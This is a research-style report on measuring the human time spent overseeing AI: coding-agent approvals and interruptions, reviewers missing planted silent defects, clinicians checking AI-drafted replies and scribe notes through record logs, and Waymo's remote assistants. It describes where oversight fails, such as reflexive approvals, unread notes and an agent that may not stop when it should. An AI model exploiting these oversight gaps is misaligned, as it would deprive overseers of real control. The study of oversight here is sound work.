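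The seven people all work for METR, and the data leave out their confidential projects and any AI tools other than Claude Code. Also, when one agent starts another, the instructions it writes can look just like a message from a person. METR checked 100 of A's messages and found no obvious mistakes of this kind, but the problem will probably grow, and a log that counts typing as human attention will need a reliable way to distinguish people's messages from agents' messages.

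### Approvals and interruptions

Besides typed messages, oversight leaves records of when users approve an agent's actions or interrupt it. In early 2026, Claude Code's default settings required the user's permission before each action, such as running a command or changing a file. Users could instead have it approve everything automatically, and could interrupt it while it worked. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records of these approvals and interruptions to show how people's habits change with experience.

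People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. An employer who measured oversight by counting approvals would conclude that experienced users pay less attention. But they also interrupted the agent more. Users with around ten sessions did so in 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users in about 9 percent. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

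Anthropic explains this as a change of strategy. New users check each step before it happens, so they seldom need to stop the agent halfway. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Suppose one developer clicks "approve" 40 times in an afternoon, at a second each, and another approves nothing but watches the agent for 20 minutes and stops it twice. A log would contain 40 records of oversight by the first developer and only two by the second, even though the second spent 20 minutes overseeing the agent and the first spent 40 seconds.

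Approvals are a poor measure of attention. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97 percent of permission requests, and many are probably clicking by reflex. The high rate doesn't prove this, since most requests are likely for safe, routine commands that a careful reader would approve too. But someone who gets a hundred requests a day, which Anthropic considers realistic, and spends three seconds on each gives them five minutes of attention a day.

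The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of attention than it looks. People who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing, so they have less need to interrupt. When they switch to automatic approval, they can stop it only by interrupting, so interruptions could rise even if they watched no more closely than before. People also interrupt for different reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32 percent were to correct the agent or give it missing technical information, but 17 percent were because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent were because the user had enough help to carry on alone. The comparison is also between different people, and those who reach 750 sessions may have been unusually hands-on from the start.

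Anthropic says only that the pattern indicates "some form of active monitoring". It also sells the product, and it later cited the 97 percent figure when it changed the default on several of its plans so that users approve fewer actions. An interruption shows that someone was there at that moment. In the other 91 percent of turns, the user may have been watching and seen no reason to interrupt, or may have been away.

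The length of the turns gives a better idea of what people were doing while the agent worked. Half of the turns last less than about 45 seconds. Few people can start other work in that time, so most of it is probably plain waiting, in pieces too short for a ten-minute diary slot. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. Hardly anyone will watch for 45 minutes, so the longest waits become on-call time that overlaps with another activity. As agents work alone for longer, a survey that asks only about waiting will miss more of the time people spend on call.

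How closely a person has to watch during that time depends partly on whether the agent asks for help. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. If an agent always asked at the right moment, its user could safely ignore it until then, but Anthropic warns that Claude Code may ask unnecessary questions and may fail to stop when it should.

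### Oversight outside the log

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews instead. The researchers, all at Microsoft, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about what they do before, during and after an agent's work. Twelve of the 17 also worked at Microsoft, and the researchers chose people who used agents heavily, so the interviews mostly describe early enthusiasts in a large company.

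They describe four kinds of oversight work. Before handing over any task, developers set limits, for example by listing things the agent must never delete, and write a file of standing instructions. They then plan each task with the agent, often breaking it into small pieces that are easier to test. They may monitor the agent while it runs, and afterwards they review what it produced.

METR's window rule would capture these activities unevenly. Planning with an agent is mostly typing messages, so almost all of it would count. Editing a file of instructions in an ordinary text editor would not count, although one developer called that file "the most important asset" and said it needed constant upkeep. Reviewing code would count only when the reviewer wrote to the agent about it.

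That last omission is serious because review was the kind of oversight that developers discussed most. Several found it harder than reviewing their own work because they did not know the code well. One spent a long time on a change as small as a font size. Others complained that they had to reread everything after each correction, because the agent might have altered other parts of the code while fixing one problem. If each reading takes 20 minutes and the developer rereads the whole change after each of three corrections, the review takes 80 minutes in total, but a survey question about "the time you spent checking the final version" would record only 20.

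Developers rarely monitored agents while they ran, and most read the agent's reasoning only when something prompted them to. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because the developers had split their work into small tasks, which the agents finished quickly. That fits the short turns in Anthropic's data. The finding may not hold for agents that run for hours, which became common only after the interviews.

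The amount of checking also depended on what the code was for. One developer approved every line of code for a larger system, because colleagues would make decisions based on how it worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. An average over all of a developer's work would describe neither case, so a survey should ask about the most recent task, or at least ask separately about important and unimportant work.

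In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), developers handed much of the reviewing to other agents. One said that by the time a change reached them, agents had already checked it for obvious mistakes and departures from the specification. Human reviewing time may then fall while the total amount of checking rises. Developers kept some of the work for themselves because they wanted to keep understanding the code. A time-use survey would record that work as oversight even if it caught no errors.

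*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that reviewing code is only part of overseeing an agent. The agent may also run commands or read passwords and keys, and these actions may not show up in the finished code. A developer could spend an hour carefully reviewing the code and never learn that the agent had opened a file of passwords. Time spent reviewing the code and time spent reviewing the agent's actions therefore need separate questions.

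No standard tool measures any of this yet. Garousi (2026), in *Human Oversight and Overload*, defines the "oversight burden" as the combined effort of reviewing, validating, repairing and integrating what AI produces. The article treats the mental strain of sifting through AI suggestions as a separate burden. It proposes reviewing time per item as a rough indicator of that strain, but notes that few development tools record it. The article draws on only eight sources, mostly practitioner blog posts and similar pieces, so it defines the burden without estimating its size. It also advises teams to set fixed periods for reviewing AI output. That may be sensible management, but in teams that follow the advice, recorded time will reflect the time the manager allowed rather than the time the work needed.

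### Minutes spent and defects found

Even a perfect record of checking time would not show whether the checking worked. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested whether it did by planting mistakes in an AI agent's code. Each of their 36 participants completed six short programming tasks with the agent. Its code was correct in two tasks, contained a mistake that made an automatic check fail in another two, and contained a silent defect, which passed the check, in the remaining two. The researchers told participants beforehand that the check covered only basic functions and that passing it did not guarantee correct code.

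Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 attempts. In 34 of the 43 attempts where they missed it (79 percent), they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. People who had fixed the defect were hardly more confident than people who had missed it, so asking overseers how sure they are would reveal very little about how well they had checked.

Time was a better guide. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Part of the extra time is a result of finding the defect, because the participant then has to repair it and test the repair. The difference therefore isn't evidence that five more minutes would have been enough to catch the defect in the other tasks.

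Nor was the difference simply one of effort, since nearly everyone did some checking. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

| What the participant did | Attempts, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked the code beyond the compulsory test | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
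| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more participants fixed the defect without going through all of these steps. In one task, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the task's example would not reveal this, nor would a test with a cancelled charge. A charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Two people could each spend five minutes testing this code and have the same entry in a time diary, even if only one of them ran a test that could find the mistake. In five attempts, participants produced the evidence that exposed the defect but did not see what it meant.

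The same study shows what a log of typing can miss. Participants spent 62 percent of their time not typing when they caught the defect, compared with 43 percent when they missed it. Multiplying these shares by the average times gives roughly 6.7 and 2.5 minutes without typing, so this accounts for most of the additional time. Some of it may have been spent waiting for the agent, but the researchers think the pauses are consistent with reading the code or thinking through unusual cases. METR's window rule could easily count ten minutes for each kind of attempt, because it cannot distinguish long pauses from short ones within a window.

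Recent experience also made a difference. When a silent defect came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 attempts. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. The second group had just six people, so this is only a hint that people may stop looking closely after a single success.

These were short laboratory exercises, mostly by programmers of moderate skill, and some participants said they would check more carefully if the stakes were high. The defects also varied in difficulty. Participants fixed one defect in 75 percent of attempts and another in 8 percent. The overall rate is therefore not a sound estimate of how many errors developers miss at work.

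One useful kind of self-report was participants' rating of how thoroughly they had checked each task. The ratings averaged 4.1 out of 5 for defects they caught and 3.5 for those they missed. People used the scale differently, so the ratings did not show who was thorough. They were informative only when the researchers compared a person's rating with that person's usual one. A survey could therefore ask people about several checks and whether each was more or less thorough than normal for them.

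Participants fixed 28 percent of the silent defects in the first half of the experiment and 51 percent in the second, after they had seen their first-half results. The share who checked beyond the compulsory test stayed at about 91 percent, but more of them tested the right things and understood the results. To learn whether the time its own staff spend checking is effective, an employer would similarly need to plant defects it already knows about or have a second person recheck a sample of the work that the first has approved.

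## Clinicians who check AI drafts and notes: time from record-system logs

Few software tools record how long people spend reviewing AI output. But for about two decades, privacy rules have required American hospitals to log clinicians' use of the electronic health record, the software that holds patients' charts, so that a hospital can find out who looked at whose chart. Researchers now use these logs to measure clinicians' work, including two tasks that involve checking AI output: answering patients with AI-drafted replies, and completing visit notes that AI has written from a recording.

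### From clicks to minutes

Each click that displays or changes patient data creates a record. The record contains the action, the time, the patient and the user, according to *Anesthesia Clinical Workload Estimated From Electronic Health Record Documentation*. In *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow*, 19 emergency physicians generated 112,396 records over 19 shifts, or about one every six seconds, including idle time.

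The log records when each click happened but not how long anything took. To work out how long each activity took, researchers have to decide which activity each click belongs to. A physician who opens a test result, for example, may be preparing for a visit or answering a patient's question about it. Researchers also have to decide how to count the gaps between clicks, because a physician could spend three minutes without a click reading or away from the computer. Most set a cut-off and count shorter gaps as work and longer ones as absence.

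In this invented example, a physician checks an AI-drafted reply and then goes for coffee:

| Time | Logged action | What the physician does next | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Opens a patient's message | Glances at it | 4 seconds |
| 10:00:04 | Opens the AI draft | Reads it | 40 seconds |
| 10:00:44 | Opens the list of medicines | Compares the doses | 80 seconds |
| 10:02:04 | Returns to the draft | Finds the wrong dose | 3 seconds |
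| 10:02:07 | Corrects the dose | Finishes | 3 seconds |
| 10:02:10 | Sends the reply | Gets coffee | 240 seconds |
| 10:06:10 | Opens the next message | | |

The measured time depends on the cut-off:

| Cut-off | Time counted as work |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 45 seconds | 50 seconds |
| 90 seconds | 2 minutes 10 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 6 minutes 10 seconds |

The 90-second cut-off gives the right answer here only by luck. If the physician had spent the 80 seconds chatting to a colleague about the weekend, the 45-second cut-off would have been right.

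Researchers have used all four of these cut-offs. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (Rule, Melnick and Apathy, 2022) reviewed 102 studies. Those that relied on ready-made figures from Epic, a large record-software company, used its 5-second cut-off. Epic's competitor Cerner allows 45 seconds, and also counts any minute with enough typing, clicking or mouse movement. Researchers who processed the raw logs themselves chose cut-offs from 30 seconds to 5 minutes. Of the 58 studies that measured active time, 24 did not explain how they defined it.

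Definitions of after-hours work vary too. Rule and his co-authors found seven different sets of hours among the studies that used fixed hours. Chart work from 6:15 to 6:45 on a weekday evening counts as after-hours under Cerner's measure, which starts at 6 p.m., and under Epic's "pajama time", which starts at 5:30, but not under another Epic measure, which starts at 7. Other studies count any work outside a clinician's scheduled appointments, sometimes allowing an extra half hour at each end of the day.

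### Replies that AI drafts

The first trials began soon after hospitals started testing AI drafts in 2023. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) compared 52 volunteer physicians in San Diego who received drafts with 70 physicians who did not. Half of the volunteers started receiving drafts three weeks after the rest. Across 10,679 replies, the drafts increased reading time by 21.8 percent and reply length by 17.9 percent. Reply time fell by 5.9 percent, but the uncertainty range ran from a 16.6 percent decrease to a 6.2 percent increase, so the drafts may not have affected it.

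The increase in reading time was small in absolute terms. In the group that got the drafts first, the median rose from 26 seconds a message to 31. Physicians presumably spent some of the extra time reading the draft, but reading time doesn't include all their checking. Tai-Seale's team measured it from when a physician selected the message until the physician clicked to start a reply. Anything the physician checked after that, such as a dose halfway through the draft, counted as reply time.

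A later study from a Dutch university hospital, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025), analysed 919 replies by 100 clinicians, who chose each time whether to start with the AI draft or a blank page. They started with the draft in 58 percent of replies, but in more than half of those they kept almost none of its text.

| How the clinician replied | Reading, median | Writing, median | Total, median |
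|---|---|---|---|
| Started with a blank page | 34 seconds | 88 seconds | 157 seconds |
| Started with the draft, kept almost none of it | 54 seconds | 100 seconds | 171 seconds |
| Started with the draft, kept more of it | 53 seconds | 74 seconds | 153 seconds |

When clinicians kept a useful part of the draft, they spent 14 seconds less writing but 19 seconds more reading, so the total hardly changed. When they discarded it, they still spent the extra time reading but saved no time writing. Clinicians probably used drafts more often for questions that were easy to answer, so the comparison isn't a fair test of the drafts. Replies based on a draft were also longer, with a median of 54 words, against 34 for those written from scratch.

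Neither study used a short inactivity cut-off, so both counted silent reading in full. But Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues assumed that more than ten minutes of reading or six minutes of writing meant an interruption, and they excluded those messages, about 4 percent for each limit. Some of the excluded messages may have been the most carefully checked, for example if a clinician phoned a specialist about the draft's advice.

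Drafts saved little time in other studies too. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies from 2023 to 2025, some with real patients but most with test messages. Clinicians edited nearly all the drafts they used. Measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

### Notes that AI writes

An AI scribe listens to a visit and drafts the note, which the clinician must check. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 238 physicians to use Nabla, Microsoft's DAX or no scribe for two months. Compared with no scribe, Nabla reduced the time physicians spent in notes by 9.5 percent, while DAX made no clear difference. The physicians used the scribes in only about three visits in ten, so the effect on those visits may have been larger.

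Two more randomised trials report the change in minutes. Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, gave 66 practitioners in Wisconsin an AI scribe in three waves over 24 weeks. Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing ambient scribes*, had 160 clinicians use two scribes one after the other, in random order. The other two studies in the table below were not randomised. Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted scribes at five American institutions with 6,772 who didn't. Harvey, Morita and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, compared clinicians in Hawaii before and after they got a scribe.

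| Study | Time in notes | After-hours work |
|---|---|---|
| Afshar and Baumann | 20 minutes less per 8-hour day | 11 minutes less, possibly chance |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | 3 minutes a day less with one scribe than with the other | No meaningful difference between scribes |
| Rotenstein and colleagues | 16 minutes less per 8 hours of appointments | 3 minutes less, possibly chance |
| Harvey and colleagues (45 frequent users) | 14 minutes less a day | 4 minutes less a day, possibly chance |

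The Wisconsin result for after-hours work depends on how the researchers treated extreme values. The summary on the website Rethinking Clinical Trials gives a reduction of 30 minutes. When Afshar and Baumann removed the highest 3 percent of observations, the reduction shrank to 11 minutes and was no longer statistically significant. They attribute the extreme values to the conversion of each person's time to an 8-hour day. After such a conversion, a clinician who sees patients for one hour and spends half an hour on records that evening would appear to do four hours of after-hours work a day.

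All five studies report time in notes as a single total, so they don't separate checking and correcting the AI's text from ordinary writing. Checking may show up in the results from the five institutions, where time on notes fell by 16.0 minutes but total time in the record system fell by only 13.4. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have spent some of the saved time reviewing notes for accuracy or answering messages, but they did not measure this. The 2.6-minute difference could also be chance, since the uncertainty range for each figure is wider than that.

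The inactivity cut-off could overstate the time that scribes save, much as unrecorded reading inflated the savings in METR's transcripts. Rotenstein's and Harvey's teams both used Epic's ready-made figures, which stop counting after 5 seconds of inactivity. Suppose a physician used to type a note for five minutes without a long pause. With a scribe, the physician reads the draft for two minutes without touching the mouse, then corrects it for one minute. The physician saves two minutes, but the log shows a saving of four because it leaves out the silent reading. The studies of drafted replies counted silent reading and found no clear saving. Notes and messages are different tasks, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the scribes' savings is real, but a researcher with the raw logs could find out by repeating the analysis with a longer cut-off.

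### Separating out the corrections

Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated*, measured editing time separately at a large Swedish health-care provider. They timed each note from the clinician's first change to the last, including pauses. The median was 93 seconds and did not fall significantly as clinicians gained experience. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the scribe, but the person who did the statistical analysis does not.

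This measure covers correcting but leaves out any reading before the first change or after the last. The 93-second figure also excludes 138,196 notes with no recorded editing time. Clinicians may have used those notes as they were, corrected them later in the main record system or thrown them away, but the data do not show which.

*Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice* instead counts editing time from when the clinician clicks into the text editor to the last keystroke. This includes reading before the first correction but excludes a final read-through. The researchers left out the time after the last keystroke to avoid counting conversations with patients or phone calls as editing. They also measure efficiency in words per minute, dividing the document's length by the editing time, so an AI that writes longer notes makes a clinician look more efficient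 even if the checking takes just as long.

### Logs and clinicians' own estimates

In Hawaii, clinicians reported a much larger drop in after-hours work than the logs recorded. Before the pilot, 25 of 79 said they spent at least eight hours a week on records outside clinic hours, and with the scribe, 6 did. In the logs, frequent users' after-hours time fell from about 27 minutes a day to 24, or by roughly 18 minutes over a five-day week. That change could hardly have moved 19 people below eight hours a week.

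The survey covered everyone in the pilot and the log figures covered only frequent users, but this is unlikely to explain the gap, because frequent users should have saved the most. The 5-second cut-off can't easily explain it either, since it would tend to make the logged saving too large. Harvey and colleagues suggest that clinicians misjudged the time, and that the scribe may have reduced their mental effort more than their hours. People who find the work easier may remember it as shorter, and in the same surveys the clinicians' rating of how mentally demanding it was to write notes fell from 12.3 to 6.6 on a 20-point scale.

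The Wisconsin interviews similarly differed from the logs. Ten participants described after-hours work as "rare" once they had the scribe, but the logs showed an average reduction of only 11 minutes, which could have been due to chance. These ten used the scribe for most or nearly all of their visits, so they may have gained more than the average participant.

Before AI scribes existed, clinicians' estimates were also higher than the logs. In *The Influence of Electronic Health Record Use on Physician Burnout*, the average estimate of after-hours time in the record system was more than five hours above the logged average. Some of that gap may be recall error, which affects stylised questions in general. But the researchers point out that clinicians may have counted email and other administrative work, which the record system doesn't log.

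The Swedish figures are further apart because the survey covered all the work on a note, including work in the main record system, while the other figure covers only editing. The 177 clinicians who answered the survey estimated that a note took 4.7 minutes with the scribe and 6.7 minutes without it. The median editing time was about a minute and a half. The three-minute gap between the editing time and the estimate with the scribe therefore doesn't measure how far people misremembered.

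### What clinicians do between clicks

Record-system logs miss the checking that clinicians do outside the system. A physician may think about a worrying sentence in an AI draft while walking to the next room, or ask a pharmacist whether the dose looks right. In 22 of the studies that Rule and colleagues reviewed, researchers acknowledged that logs miss work outside the record system. In 17, they warned that current measures may understate even the time spent in it, for example because people read without clicking.

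Logs can also miss whole groups of people. The reviewed studies that used the software companies' ready-made figures covered only physicians and senior practitioners such as nurse practitioners. If a clinic asked its nurses to check AI drafts before the physicians saw them, those figures would show the drop in physicians' time but not the nurses' extra work.

It is especially hard to tell from a log whether somebody read a note before signing it. Suppose two physicians each sign an AI-written note eight seconds after opening it, but one read the draft on paper a minute earlier and the other didn't read it at all. Their logs could be identical. A lack of edits doesn't prove that a note went unread, because some notes don't need any. Clinicians in Hawaii rated 494 AI-written notes and said that 21 percent required no changes.

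Setting a minimum time wouldn't solve this. The Swedish scribe makes clinicians wait for a review period before they can transfer a note to the patient's record, and managers can monitor how often clinicians edit. The wait guarantees a gap in the log, but a clinician may not spend it reading the note. Clinicians who know that managers count edits also have a reason to make a few unnecessary ones.

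### Whether logs make diaries unnecessary

Unlike diaries, logs don't rely on memory, miss short tasks or need busy people to fill them in. They also cover every working day instead of one or two, so a hospital can add up the time clinicians spend reading thousands of patients' messages, even at half a minute each. *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care* adds that logs collect data without a human observer.

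But it also says that people have to interpret the data and check their conclusions against real behaviour, ideally by observing the work directly. Researchers seldom make such checks. Rule and his co-authors found that only 8 of the 102 studies they reviewed reported validating their measures at all. *Measurement of clinical documentation burden among physicians and nurses* counts 28 studies that used logs to measure documentation time, but only two that combined different ways of collecting data.

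Where researchers have compared logs with observation, the logs have been accurate about the timing of simple events. *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* had observers record when events such as check-in and log-in happened during 101 visits. On average, their times were within about a minute of those in the logs. This supports using logs to establish when somebody started work on a computer, but not to establish what they were doing during a 40-second gap, which is the harder problem when the work is reading.

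A small diary study could supply that missing information. Suppose a hospital's logs show 100 hours of active time under a 5-second cut-off, plus 60 hours in gaps of between five seconds and two minutes. The hospital asks a random sample of clinicians, soon after such gaps, what they were doing, perhaps with a phone app like the one Bittman proposed. If they were checking or otherwise working for 70 percent of the gap time, the best estimate is

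100 + 0.7 × 60 = 142 hours.

From the logs alone, the answer could be anywhere from 100 to 160. Clinicians in the diary sample could also record conversations with colleagues and work on paper, which would otherwise be missing from the total. The sample would not need to be large, because most of the hours would still come from the logs.

The hospital would have to repeat the diary study after introducing an AI scribe, because the usual reason for a gap in the middle of a note might change from an interruption to the physician reading the draft. If the hospital kept the old 70 percent, it would misjudge how much time the scribe saved, even though its logs were complete.

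## Remote assistants for driverless taxis: paying people to be available

Companies that run driverless taxis pay people to sit at a desk in a control room until a car requests help, so waiting between requests is part of the job. In a hospital log, by contrast, a gap between two clicks may be silent reading or a coffee break. Waymo, whose taxis ran in six American cities in early 2026, has published how many of these remote assistants it has on duty. That number is enough to calculate staffed hours, but not how much of that time the assistants spend helping cars.

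### What a remote assistant does

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies that run driverless vehicles how people assist the vehicles remotely. Aurora's trucks can request a person's judgment about something like an unusual road closure, according to the company's reply (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Motional's letter describes a car that finds a pickup area blocked, stops and sends a remote assistant a proposed plan. The assistant may approve the plan or suggest two lane changes to get around the blockage. The car's software then makes the manoeuvre only if its sensors show that it is safe.

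Nearly all the companies say their assistants cannot steer or brake. The main exception is Tesla, whose staff may drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort. If remote help fails, somebody has to go to the vehicle. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) calls this person a field operator. In its scheme, a remote operator deals with only one vehicle at a time, while a fleet manager looks after the rest.

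According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), its assistants respond only when a car's software requests information. They do not watch the cars between requests. The task may be as small as checking whether a cabin is clean. In its letter to Markey, Waymo says the average time from request to advice is "a matter of seconds", after which the assistant returns to a pool and waits for a request from any other car.

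### Waymo's staffed hours

On 17 February 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any given time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. Each week the vehicles provided over 400,000 rides and drove over four million miles. A week has 168 hours, so the rest is arithmetic:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Staffed hours a week | 70 × 168 | 11,760 |
| Vehicles per assistant on duty | 3,000 ÷ 70 | 43 |
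| Staffed time per ride | 11,760 hours ÷ 400,000 | 1.8 minutes |
| Staffed time per mile | 11,760 hours ÷ 4,000,000 | 10.6 seconds |

The last two results are slightly too high, because the true numbers of rides and miles were above the round figures. The figure of 43 vehicles per assistant may be much higher than anyone's actual workload. According to *SB 1246* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Transportation's analysis of a California bill on driverless vehicles, it is unclear how many of the 3,000 vehicles operate at once. If half of them did, each assistant would cover about 21.

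Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes at least 294 full-time workers at 40 hours a week, and more once they take holidays. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines. An American time-use survey would miss them, and would be very unlikely to sample even one of the 150 or so in the United States. Employers' records are the only practical source for an occupation this small. Pricing the work is also harder because the replacement cost of the same request could depend on which country's assistant takes it.

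Waymo does not appear to have published a newer count of assistants, although the service has grown. *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (The Star, 2026) reports that it operated in 15 American cities by August. State data cited in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) show 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week. Dividing the February staff count by the newer ride count would give a lower figure per ride, but that figure would be meaningless if Waymo has hired more assistants since. Hubbard also reports that the cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. Staffed time per ride therefore includes help for empty cars, and could rise just because cars travel further between passengers.

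### Who is missing from the 70

The 70 include Waymo's Event Response Team, which handles collisions and speaks to the police. They don't appear to include the people who talk to passengers, the supervisors, or the crews who fetch stranded cars. They also don't include depot workers like the one Reist interviewed about the mess passengers leave in *Cleaning Up Poop* (2026). Fetching a car that its software cannot move is AI oversight because the worker has to take over from the system, but cleaning a car is not.

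Some of the missing time is spent on call. In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates taxi services, Waymo (2026) describes a 24-hour team of incident managers and a network of more than 100 experts "available 24/7" for serious incidents. If 100 experts were always reachable, they would supply 16,800 on-call hours a week, more than the assistants' total staffed time. They probably take turns, which would make the total far smaller, but the filing doesn't include their schedule.

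Public employees do some of the work too. Conklin (2026), in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, objects that companies need not send anyone to a stalled vehicle, which may leave local emergency staff to deal with it. Conklin lobbies for California's cities, which do not want to pay for this work. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes Los Angeles firefighters opening the door to check on a passenger who had fallen asleep. A human driver would have woken him. GDP already includes the firefighters' wages, but as spending on fire protection, so they would not appear in any account of robotaxis.

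### What the companies would not disclose

Senator Edward J. Markey asked the seven companies how often their remote assistants step in, and all of them declined to answer, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Without that number, nobody outside the companies can work out how much of the staffed time is active.

Most of the companies gave reasons for not saying how often their vehicles request help. Waymo, May Mobility and Tesla said that answering would reveal trade secrets. Waymo argued that competitors could use the data to judge how fast its engineering was improving. May Mobility added that its rate changes constantly and that companies don't measure it in a standard way, so the numbers could mislead. Nuro said that giving specific details about its operations could create security weaknesses, compromise privacy or disclose confidential information. Aurora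 replied only that the frequency varies. Motional gave no rate but said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of requests in 2022 and about 6 percent by 2026.

The objection about comparability has some merit, because one company might count every request and another only those that a person answered. At Waymo the two counts would differ greatly, since its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an assistant replies. For this reason, Waymo considers the total number of requests irrelevant to how well its software drives. Markey's staff, however, treat frequent requests as evidence that the cars are less autonomous than advertised.

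To measure labour, the companies could avoid this dispute by publishing the minutes assistants spend on requests instead of the number of requests. A request that resolves itself would then count only for the seconds somebody spent looking at it. Waymo could presumably produce the figure, since it logs every interaction and measures assistants' handling time. Its commercial worry would remain, because a falling total would still show competitors that the software was improving.

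The possible answers vary widely. The table shows how many hours of active oversight 400,000 rides would require under different assumptions, and what share of the 11,760 staffed hours each total represents.

| Requests that take up an assistant's time | At 10 seconds each | At 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| One for every ten rides | 111 hours (1%) | 333 hours (3%) |
| One per ride | 1,111 hours (9%) | 3,333 hours (28%) |
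| Three per ride | 3,333 hours (28%) | 10,000 hours (85%) |

All six results are compatible with what Waymo has disclosed.

The companies' terms can obscure how much of a shift assistants spend waiting for requests. May Mobility reports 6 hours and 55 minutes of "active working time" per shift, and Tesla reports 7.5 hours of "in-seat active work". Both figures are the shift minus breaks. An assistant who sat at the desk all day and received no requests would still have worked nearly seven "active" hours by May Mobility's definition.

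Breaks also mean that fewer people are available than are at work. At May Mobility, someone who is at work for 8 hours and 15 minutes is available for about 84 percent of that time. With that schedule, a company would need roughly 84 people on shift to have 70 at their desks. Waymo's figure is for assistants "on duty", which could mean everyone on shift or only those at their desks.

### Why some staffed time has to be idle

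Suppose a control room receives 60 requests an hour, which take two minutes each on average. That is two hours of activity every hour, so two people could keep up only if a new request arrived each time one of them finished. But requests bunch together, and some take five minutes, so with only two people the queue would keep growing.

Call centres plan for this with the Erlang C model, named after a Danish engineer who studied telephone exchanges. It assumes that requests arrive at random and independently, that handling times vary widely around their average, and that every request stays in the queue until somebody answers it. For two hours of work per hour and five people on duty, the calculation starts with a term for the times when all five are busy:

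*T* = (2⁵ ÷ 5!) × 5 ÷ (5 − 2) = 0.444

The share of requests that have to wait is then

*T* ÷ (1 + 2 + 2²/2! + 2³/3! + 2⁴/4! + *T*) = 0.444 ÷ 7.444 = 6 percent.

The same method gives the results for other numbers of staff:

| People on duty | Requests that wait | Average wait for those requests | Time each person is busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 44% | 2 minutes | 67% |
| 4 | 17% | 1 minute | 50% |
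| 5 | 6% | 40 seconds | 40% |
| 6 | 2% | 30 seconds | 33% |

With five people, the room has five staffed hours for every two active ones. The other three are on-call time, which keeps the waits short. If an employer saw that people were busy for only 40 percent of their shift and cut the team to three, nearly half the requests would have to wait.

Larger control rooms need proportionately less spare time, because a burst of requests in one place is more likely to coincide with a lull in another. With ten times as many requests, 28 people, rather than 50, would be enough to keep the share of requests that wait at about 6 percent, and they would be busy 71 percent of the time. A pool of 70 could be busy 80 percent of the time with about 5 percent of requests waiting. Waymo's 11,760 staffed hours could therefore be mostly active. The active share is probably lower than this suggests, because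 each assistant may answer only the kinds of request they have passed a test for, which splits the 70 into smaller pools. The ratio of active to staffed time at one company is a poor guide to the ratio at another, even if their cars need help equally often.

Erlang C also assumes that requests are independent. That assumption failed on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation first. At about 5 p.m. requests began to far exceed their usual volume and replies slowed, so some cars stood at intersections until an assistant could answer. Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 p.m.

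Between noon and 11 p.m., Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. Over 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself, and some were unrelated to dark signals. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times that day, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes.

In the invented control room, a similar surge might triple the requests to 180 an hour. Six hours of work would then arrive every hour, but five people can do only five, so 30 more requests would be waiting after one hour and 60 after two. If those five were surveyed about an ordinary Tuesday, they would report being idle for most of it, and their answers would not show that the team was too small for a blackout. It would be better to record the busiest hour separately from the average.

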